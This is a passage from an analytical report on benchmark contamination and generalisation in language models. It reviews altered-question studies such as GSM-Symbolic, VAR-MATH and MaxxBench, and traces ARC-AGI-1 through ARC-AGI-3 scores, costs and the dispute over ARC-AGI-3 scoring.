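Traces of hidden tests also appear in finished models. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done on a computer, one task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a set range, which the instructions do not give. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI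 judge counted these mentions, and a model could have guessed some of the rules from ordinary practice. However, the study also cites Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule and found that K3.1 kept applying the old one, which guessing does not explain well.

A model that recites nothing may still have seen the test, since strict matching misses paraphrases and partial memories. Other methods look for indirect signs:

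- *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asks models to fill in missing parts of a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.
- *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares scores across benchmarks, looking for a test whose scores became inflated after its release.

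*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several kinds of contamination detection method on deliberately contaminated models and found the methods less reliable for reasoning models.

Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of leaks, but Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it delays saturation. A developer may also have access to private questions. OpenAI, for example, helped to fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

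### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

One way to check whether a model has learned a skill or memorised answers is to test it on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems similar in style and difficulty. Some model families scored noticeably lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the scores of the strongest models of the time dropped little.

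In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models tended to do worse on the 5,000 new versions than on the originals. The team also added irrelevant facts to some questions. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the largest performance drops from inserted clauses or changed values at more than 60%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

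Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models on the questions with changed names and numbers, but not on those with irrelevant facts. The comparison is less precise than 5,000 questions would suggest, because they come from only 100 originals. A model that gets 80% of those originals right has a standard error of 4 points on that score alone. Versions of the same question tend to be easy or hard together, so they are not independent evidence. To account for this, they used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the templates. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop in score.

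The new questions also contained larger numbers. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The tank question from the start of this report, with 240, 40, 60 and 20 litres, has a γ of about 7.1. If every number were ten times larger, γ would be 11.1, although the question would be solved the same way. After the team controlled for γ, the drop was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models. For 5 of the 8, it also stopped being significant under each of four other prompt formats, including two that ask for a short program so that a computer does the arithmetic.

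The re-test weakens the argument that a drop shared by so many models must be real. All of them answered the same 100 original questions, and if those happened to have easy numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions. The re-test still doesn't show that the other models generalise perfectly, since a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a real drop of a few points.

### Altered questions for newer models

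Most of the models in those studies date from 2024 or earlier and were not trained to reason at length. *VAR-MATH* (2025) used questions from the American mathematics competitions AMC and AIME to test models that had this training. It replaced the numbers in each question with several sets of values.

The study scores the results under a strict rule, which requires a model to solve every version of a question, and a loose rule, which gives partial credit. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five versions gets all five right only 59% of the time, so its strict score would be far below its original score even if it had memorised nothing. The loose rule avoids this problem.

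On the 2023 AMC questions, the loose score of Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, a base model, was 38.5% below its original score. The decline was 2.6% for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which has extra training in reasoning. Harder numbers alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between models of the same size, although a model that reasons better would also handle harder numbers better.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changed a detail in well-known logic puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. The best of the 11 models it tested were close to perfect on the original puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones. Many of the wrong answers were remembered solutions to the original puzzles. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

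For coding, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated Lo and Lo's MaxxBench experiment. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the hidden tests to match. The repeat tested two models released in 2026 and used the same harness for the original and altered tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
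|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

With 89 tasks, these drops are about 1.9 and 2.5 times their standard error if one treats the two versions as separate samples. The drops are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain. The study reports no human results on the two versions, so part of the drops could come from harder tasks.

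### Three causes of a drop

A model may do worse on new questions because it memorised the old answers, because its training prepared it for that type of question, or because the new questions are harder. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of the second cause. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it can solve the next one out of habit, even though it has never seen that question. The designs above differ in which of these causes they can detect.

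| Design | Memorised answers | Training for the format | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to recite the test | Detects exact recall | Does not detect it | No effect |
| New questions in the same style, matched for difficulty | Score drops | Little or no drop | Ruled out if the match is good |
| New numbers, same method | Score drops | Little or no drop | Possible, for example with larger numbers |
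| A small change that makes the old method fail | Score drops, often with the old answer | Score drops, often with the old method | Score drops, with more varied mistakes |
| Questions dated after the model's training | Score drops | Little or no drop | Possible |

New questions in the same style are the best way to isolate the effect of memorised answers, but they show little about the effect of training for the format, because that training helps just as much with the new questions. Regularly refreshed tests rely on recent questions, which have the same weakness, and contests also vary in difficulty from year to year. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) instead alters old problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and tries to keep them equally difficult.

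Testing whether a model relies on a practised method requires a different kind of change. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes two tests made from the hardest problems in MATH. One makes small changes that leave the original method intact, and the other changes each problem so that the method fails. A model that does well on the first and badly on the second has probably learned the method without learning when to use it. But the second set is also somewhat harder, so researchers need to compare the model with human solvers or examine its errors closely. If the model gives the original problem's answer, or keeps applying a rule that the changed problem contradicts, it is relying on memory or habit, because difficulty alone would not produce those errors.

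### How well current models handle new questions of the same kind

The MaxxBench repeat is the most useful evidence here on recent models. Both models kept more than 80% of their original score on altered tasks, so they had learned much more than a list of answers. If the altered tasks were somewhat harder, the models generalise even better than their scores suggest. The original scores still overstated how well the models handle small changes, by up to 13 points for one model and 16 for the other.

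In mathematics, the evidence is weaker for the best models. The re-test of GSM-Symbolic left out OpenAI's models, and the largest drop in *VAR-MATH* was for a small base model. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, the leader on FrontierMath Tier 4. The results so far are consistent with high but incomplete near generalisation that varies widely between models. They do not support the claim that high scores come mostly from memorised answers, but they do justify disregarding a lead of a few points on an old public test.

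## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: what happened when the test was replaced

Changing a few numbers or conditions in a question shows whether a model can handle a slightly different version. The ARC Prize Foundation made a much larger change in March 2025, when it followed ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. Several AI systems took both tests, so their scores show how far the ability behind a good result extends, if we allow for the difference in difficulty.

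### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in the solution or training it on enough examples. A program that has played a hundred million games of chess may beat every human, but that is little evidence of how quickly it would learn a new game.

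Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, its efficiency on one task is

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. Suppose two systems with negligible prior knowledge both solve 80 out of 100 puzzles, one after practising on 1,000 similar puzzles and the other after 100,000. A leaderboard would rank them as equal, but by this measure the first is about 100 times as efficient.

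Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to limit how much prior knowledge and experience could help. Every task has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The tasks need no language or facts, only "core knowledge" such as recognising objects, counting and simple geometry. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, the report on that year's contest, children typically have this knowledge before the age of four (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

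In 2019, nobody yet knew whether people or systems with high ARC scores would also do well on other tasks, and Chollet did not claim to have shown that the test was valid.

### How a task works

Each task usually has two to five pairs of grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Here is an invented task on three-by-three grids. In the first pair, a blue cell moves from the top of the middle column to the bottom. Several rules would fit this. Coloured cells might move down two rows, the top and bottom rows might swap places, or coloured cells might fall until something stops them. In the second pair, the left column has a red cell at the top and a grey one at the bottom. The grey cell stays in place, and the red one moves down one row and rests on it. Of the three rules, only the falling rule fits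 both pairs. The new grid has a green cell at the top of the right column and a yellow one directly below it. The yellow cell falls to the bottom, and the green one lands on it in the middle row.

The solver must produce the whole output grid and gets two attempts. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

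### Scores on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and two unpublished sets of 100, one private and one semi-private. In the contests, entrants' programs run on the private set without internet access, so the tasks cannot leak to outside companies. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. A contest entry in 2024 could spend about $10 on computing for 100 tasks, while an entry on the leaderboard for commercial models could spend up to $10,000.

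| Date | System | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Icecuber, contest winner | Private | 20% |
| 2023 | MindsAI, contest entry | Private | 33% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, asked directly | Semi-private | 5% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program search | Semi-private | 43% |
| November 2024 | The ARChitects, contest winner | Private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, low computing | Semi-private | 75.7% |
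| December 2024 | o3 preview, high computing | Semi-private | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | Semi-private | 53.0% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports the preview scores, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports the score for the released o3. The other scores come from the 2024 contest report. MindsAI reached 55.5% in 2024 but was ineligible for a prize because it kept its code private.

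Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best ARC score rose only to about 33%. Scores then jumped when systems began adapting to each task as they solved it. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs per task and selected among them by how well they reproduced the example pairs, which raised the model's score from 5% to 43%. The ARChitects used test-time training, which briefly trains a model on each task's example pairs and altered copies of them.

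A score of about 50% on this test is less impressive than it looks, because the entrants in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks using variations of brute-force search, which tries huge numbers of candidate programs until one fits. More computing therefore raises the score. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85%, the threshold for the contest's main prize, if it tried about 100 million programs per task, at a total cost of several million dollars.

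The o3 preview also used a lot of compute, but estimates of its cost disagree. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes $6,677 for the low-compute run on the 400 public tasks, or about $17 per task. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives $200 per task for low compute and $20,000 for high. At $200 each, the 100 semi-private tasks would have cost $20,000, twice the limit that ARC Prize set for that run. The $17 figure therefore fits the original announcement better, though it is still about 170 times the contest budget per task.

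OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on the public training tasks, which exist partly for that purpose. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored much lower. It was a different model, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize for *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 at a negligible cost per task, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The first two people to try the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, so the test had little room left for further progress.

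### The design of ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's team started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, long before o3. One problem they wanted to fix was brute-force search. Another was that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each score could reveal a little about those tasks, since a team that gained a point by changing one part of its program learned something about a hidden task. The public evaluation tasks also seemed easier than the private ones. Some people could solve over 97% of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort, so it could not measure the upper range of human reasoning.

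Most tasks in ARC-AGI-1 need a single rule, such as "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2 tasks usually combine several rules or make one depend on something else in the grid. In one task, the solver stacks shapes at the left or right edge depending on the colour of their outlines. In another, a key in the grid shows what colour a shape should be based on how many holes it has.

ARC Prize paid members of the public to try candidate tasks in supervised 90-minute sessions, plus $5 for each task they solved. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and got 62% of them right. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its grids within two tries. It then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets differed by no more than one percentage point. This makes scores on the three sets easier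 to compare than they were for ARC-AGI-1.

The human score of 100% on the final evaluation sets follows from how the team chose the tasks. It kept only tasks that people had solved, and at least two people solved each one. A typical person would score lower. Individual attempts at the final tasks succeeded 75% of the time when the team grouped the results by task, and 66% of the time for single test grids. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* gives the average test-taker's score as 60%. A system that scores 70% is therefore already doing about as well as the people in the study.

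Participants' jobs and their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles did not clearly predict how well they performed. This supports the claim that the tasks need little specialised knowledge.

### The fall from version 1 to version 2

Replacing ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2 created a natural experiment. Chollet and colleagues list seven systems with scores on the semi-private sets of both versions in May 2025. Five of them appear here.

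| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects (2024 contest) | 56.0% | 2.5% | 4% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | 6% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Icecuber (2020 contest) | 17.0% | 1.6% | 9% |

All five systems lost more than nine tenths of their score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize treats anything below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, and the sampling error supports this. With 120 tasks, a score of 3.0% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test could not distinguish between these systems.

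None of the seven systems compared had come close to saturating ARC-AGI-1; the best scored 56%. The o3 preview did much better, but it is not among the seven. The systems' lower scores on ARC-AGI-2 look like evidence that they had learned the first test without learning to reason more generally, but the comparison covers only systems with middling scores on that test. It doesn't show how a system with nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-1 would have done on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025.

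Much of the fall also came from how ARC-AGI-2 was designed. Suppose that 49% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 were open to brute-force search, as in the private set, and that o3 solved all of them. Since o3 scored 53%, it would have solved 4 of the other 51 tasks in every 100, or 8%. Removing the easy tasks would have cut its score from 53% to 8% without any change in what it could do. This is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the choice of tasks could affect the score.

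Combining rules makes scores fall further. If a system has a 53% chance of finding each rule and the chances are independent, it will solve 28% of tasks with two rules and 15% of tasks with three. A person who finds each rule 97% of the time will solve 94% and 91%. A small change in the puzzles can therefore produce a large gap between people and machines, even if both are as good at finding each rule as before.

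People found the new tasks harder too. The ARC-AGI-2 paper reports that people took 2.7 minutes on average to complete one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later paper on the series, puts the figure at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. Human accuracy is hard to compare because only two people took the original private set, but their scores of 97% and 98% are well above the averages on the new one.

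Icecuber, a search program with no training data to remember, lost about as large a share of its score as the language models did, which is evidence against memorised answers as the explanation for the fall. The fall does show that a system could solve half of ARC-AGI-1 and still have almost no ability to handle several interacting rules. The systems failed to generalise to harder tasks in a familiar format, which is a smaller step than moving to a new kind of task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, likewise finds that systems combining program synthesis with test-time adaptation did not yet generalise robustly across the ARC-AGI versions.

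### The recovery, and what it cost

GPT-5.6 also scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, about 16 months after the benchmark was released. NVARC, which won the contest in November 2025, had scored 24%. The table lists the scores with a known cost per task.

| System | Date | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner | November 2025 | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
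| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Late 2025 | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |

These figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Poetiq's harness has the model propose a solution, check it and improve it over several rounds. The harness added 23 points to Gemini's score but multiplied the cost by 38. With a later model, GPT-5.2, Poetiq reported 75%, though not on the semi-private set.

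Contest systems kept up with commercial ones on ARC-AGI-1 for most of 2024, when the best entry on each leaderboard scored about 54%, but they fell far behind on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents per task, so Poetiq's harness would have cost more than 70 times the limit. But the budget cannot fully explain the gap if GPT-5.6 needs as little computing as The Algorithmic Bridge reports.

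Chollet and colleagues say that the models became better at reasoning and that their developers also trained them on similar puzzles. They found that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. Those are the usual ARC colours, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither colours nor ARC. Its training data must have included ARC material.

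A private test set does not protect against this kind of training for the format, because a model can practise falling objects, symmetry, counting holes and other common concepts on generated puzzles without seeing any private task. One collection has 400,000 ARC-style tasks, and a separate program can generate unlimited new examples of the 400 original training tasks. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting. They could not tell whether developers had trained models this way on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

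In Chollet's formula, this practice increases the experience in the denominator. The model gains a real skill that it can apply to puzzles it hasn't seen, but that skill is weaker evidence of how efficiently the model would learn something unfamiliar.

Poetiq says that GPT-5.2 had no special training or adjustments for its system, but this does not cover what OpenAI had included in the model's training. The Decoder also reports an observer's objection that the method is specific to ARC and may not transfer to other problems. ARC Prize describes the refinement harnesses it has seen so far in the same way, though it expects developers to build more general ones.

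There is also evidence for broader ability. Chollet and colleagues write that reasoning models have some genuine ability to adapt to tasks they were not trained on, provided their training covered the wider subject. In 2025, such models also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in a leading university programming contest, which practice on coloured grids would not explain.

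The contest results suggest that practice on puzzles alone was not enough for a high score. NVARC relied heavily on generated puzzles and still solved only 24% of the private tasks. A commercial developer could use far more puzzles and a much larger model, so this does not rule out practice as the main cause of the later scores. To find out, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training included ARC-style puzzles, and compare their scores on ARC-AGI-2.

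*PotARCin* (2026) uses a different method that doesn't need access to the training data. It tests whether a model that produces the right grid for an ARC-AGI-1 task can also use the same rule in closely related ways. For example, a person who understands that objects fall should be able to do more with that rule than fill in one grid.

### Small solvers built for ARC

Some researchers have built small systems that only solve ARC puzzles. These systems' scores help show how much general ability a given score requires. A neural network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

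| Solver | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | About 76% | About 17% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | No neural network | Not given | 13.33% |

The first result comes from *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), by the IT services company Cognizant. Cognizant trained the model from scratch on ARC data alone, including the example pairs from the public evaluation tasks but not the answers used for scoring. The model has a vocabulary of 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four to mark rows and grids. The team trained it on recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged puzzles so that it would learn the rules and ignore surface details. They also gave it the row and column of every cell, because a plain list of cells doesn't show which ones are neighbours. Training and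 testing took a little over four hours in total on one graphics processor.

Cognizant reported its own scores on the public sets, where scores tend to be higher. In the 2024 contest report, one system scored 62.8% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but 47.5% on the semi-private ones. A similar drop would put Cognizant's model at about 61%, still above the released o3 at its medium setting.

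CompressARC has an even stronger claim to efficiency. It starts each puzzle with random parameters and learns only from that puzzle, by searching for the shortest description of its grids. It therefore has almost no experience in Chollet's sense, although its design includes some knowledge of grids and symmetry. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

AlexNot uses no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it builds short programs, keeps those that best compress the example grids and varies them to find better ones. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as symmetry guide the search. By Case and Danger's own figures, AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Combined with NVARC,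 it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Well-guided search can evidently still solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

None of these systems can hold a conversation or solve a word problem. A system could therefore score 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with no ability outside coloured grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet's definition of intelligence averages over a range of tasks. ARC restricts prior knowledge and experience, but it covers a very narrow range of tasks.

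Large models can reach the same score by another route, so they are not necessarily as narrow as the small solvers. Scores on the two versions give some evidence of a difference. Cognizant's model drops from 76% on ARC-AGI-1 to 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and the Tiny Recursive Model from 45% to 8%, while GPT-5.6 scores above 90% on both. GPT-5.6 can handle combinations of rules that the small solvers mostly fail, though these scores don't show how much it relies on practice and how much on reasoning. This ability did not carry over well to the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, where it scored under 10%.

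## Interactive tests: ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over its scores

ARC-AGI-3 still uses coloured grids, but each grid is now the screen of a small game. The player presses a key, sees what changes and presses another. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals.

In an invented game of this kind, the screen shows a blue square, a grey wall with a gap in it and, behind the wall, the red outline of a cross. The player presses keys and finds that four of them move the square and that the wall blocks it. ARC Prize calls this exploration. When the square touches a yellow cell, it turns into a blue cross, and the player concludes that yellow cells change its shape, which is modelling. The outline now looks like a place for the cross, so the player makes reaching it the goal. Finally, the player plans a route, first to the yellow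 cell and then through the gap. The next level adds another rule, perhaps a second yellow cell that changes the cross back into a square.

### The case for interactive tests

ARC Prize's argument starts from the claim that, outside a test, people rarely receive all the information they need and have to find the rest. This is true of many tasks, though usually only in part. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, has to find the cause but already knows the goal. Players of ARC-AGI-3 must also discover what counts as winning.

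Hiding a rule in ARC-AGI-3 is fairer than leaving out the function name in SWE-bench Verified, because a player can discover the rule by trying things, while a model could only guess the name. The games are still much simpler than most work. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and that they lack the complexity of the real world.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a single answer cannot show how a system explores or chooses a goal. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, discussed this limit of the earlier puzzles in a 2025 talk at an AI Engineer conference. A grid puzzle supplies all the necessary information at the start, so the solver has to model a rule but never has to decide what to look at next. If modelling a rule and deciding where to look are separate abilities, some models should do well on the puzzles and badly in the games.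 ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores from October and November 2026, shows several models with this pattern.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
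| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small is 2 points behind Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-1, about 10 points behind on ARC-AGI-2 and 95 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. The table has no column for the harness, which can change an ARC-AGI-3 score by tens of points, so some of the 95-point gap may come from differences in harness. A low score also doesn't show which ability a model lacks. The model may explore badly, misread the rules, pursue the wrong goal or forget what it has learned.

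ARC Prize argues that a system cannot rely on recall if it has to learn the rules during the test, but this holds only for games the system has never seen. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A model can also practise on generated games that resemble the real ones. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the test, ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and says its official leaderboard will discount it as far as possible.

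Other interactive tests have the same weakness. The tasks in Terminal-Bench take many steps on a computer, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to remember hidden rules for some of them. New commercial games offer a partial check. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model cannot have read a guide to that game in training, but it may have read many about the first Slay the Spire. An interactive test therefore rules out recall only to the extent that its games differ from older ones.

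### 135 unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. The unpublished games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

An in-house studio designed the games around the same kind of core knowledge as the earlier puzzles and left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

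Each game's screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. ARC Prize ran programs that press keys at random, and aimed for levels that such a program would win no more than once in 10,000 tries. It accepts higher odds on first levels, which serve as tutorials. For example, random play wins the first level of the public game ls20 once in 355 tries.

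About ten members of the public then tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. 
The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates. They received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize considered a game for the final sets only if at least two people had completed every level on their first attempt.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on this selection rule and doesn't describe a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists plays and solutions for each of the public games, which are the easier ones. In total, 145 of the 342 plays (42%) were complete solutions. All ten players completed the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35.

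### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline h by the number of actions the model took, a, and squares the result:

level score = (h / a)²

With a baseline of 10 actions, a model scores 100% if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model isn't penalised for thinking longer between them.

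The square in RHAE is meant to penalise blind search. In 2025, ARC Prize ran a preview contest that ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that an entry could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. Under RHAE, such a search scores almost nothing even when it succeeds.

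In official runs, ARC Prize also saves money by stopping a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore earns at least 4%, and the 1% case above would in practice score zero. ARC Prize considers the lost credit negligible. That is true for the level itself, but a model stopped on an early level also cannot attempt the later ones, which it might have played more efficiently.

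Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then fails scores 10/21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those four levels, it scores 12%, although it has completed two thirds of the game's levels. The total score is the average over all games.

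A model that beats the baseline on a level can score up to 115% for it, according to ARC Prize's documentation. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.) A model can't score above 100% for a whole game, but extra credit on one level can make up for a weaker score on another. In the six-level game, a model with 115% on the first five levels could take 26% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%. ARC Prize's explanation that a score of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level is therefore not quite right.

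### Which human is the baseline?

The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize changed this in April 2026 because a player who made one lucky early choice could set a standard that others had little chance of matching. The current version of the paper, dated 20 April, uses the "upper median" for each level. ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and takes the middle player, or the one of the two middle players who used more actions if the number of players is even. ARC Prize's September comparison with GPT-6 Astra also uses a median of the players who completed the level.

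ARC Prize estimates that the new baseline and the 115% cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The baseline for the hardest levels did not change, because when only two or three people complete a level, the second-best player is also the upper median.

Both baselines leave out everyone who failed, so a score of 100% means roughly matching the efficiency of a typical person who succeeds. On a late level, the median is taken over the few players who got that far, and the median player is probably much better than the average participant. Bigio and Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score near 50% is typical of the people in the study.

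momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". The complaint is that ARC Prize chose a metric that guarantees people a high score, punishes anything below human efficiency and cannot measure anything above it. The criticism of the headline is fair, because it compares what the best few people could do with how well each model did on average. But even against 48%, the gap in March was enormous. The criticism of the upper end also holds, since the cap hides how far a model exceeds the baseline. The test is less all-or-nothing than momom2 suggests, however, as several models have scored between 5% and 65%.

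### From under 1% to 62.7%

At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. In April, after the change in scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.4%, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reported a record 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. These scores are on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's own harness, although ARC Prize changed the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8.

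Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. The Decoder warns against comparing that figure directly with its ARC-AGI-3 score, since ARC-AGI-1 counts solved puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 squares an efficiency ratio. But the scoring formula doesn't explain the whole drop. A model that completed every ARC-AGI-3 level within the action limit would score at least 4%. Gemini scored 0.40% under the April rules, so the levels it completed can have carried no more than a tenth of the total weight, and it failed to complete the rest within the limit.

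### Discarded reasoning and a shortened history

ARC Prize's *Blog* lists its 1 May analysis of how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 performed on the test. The analysis prompted Bigio and Sanders to look at OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw it spend a long time on each action and make little progress, and they traced much of the trouble to the harness.

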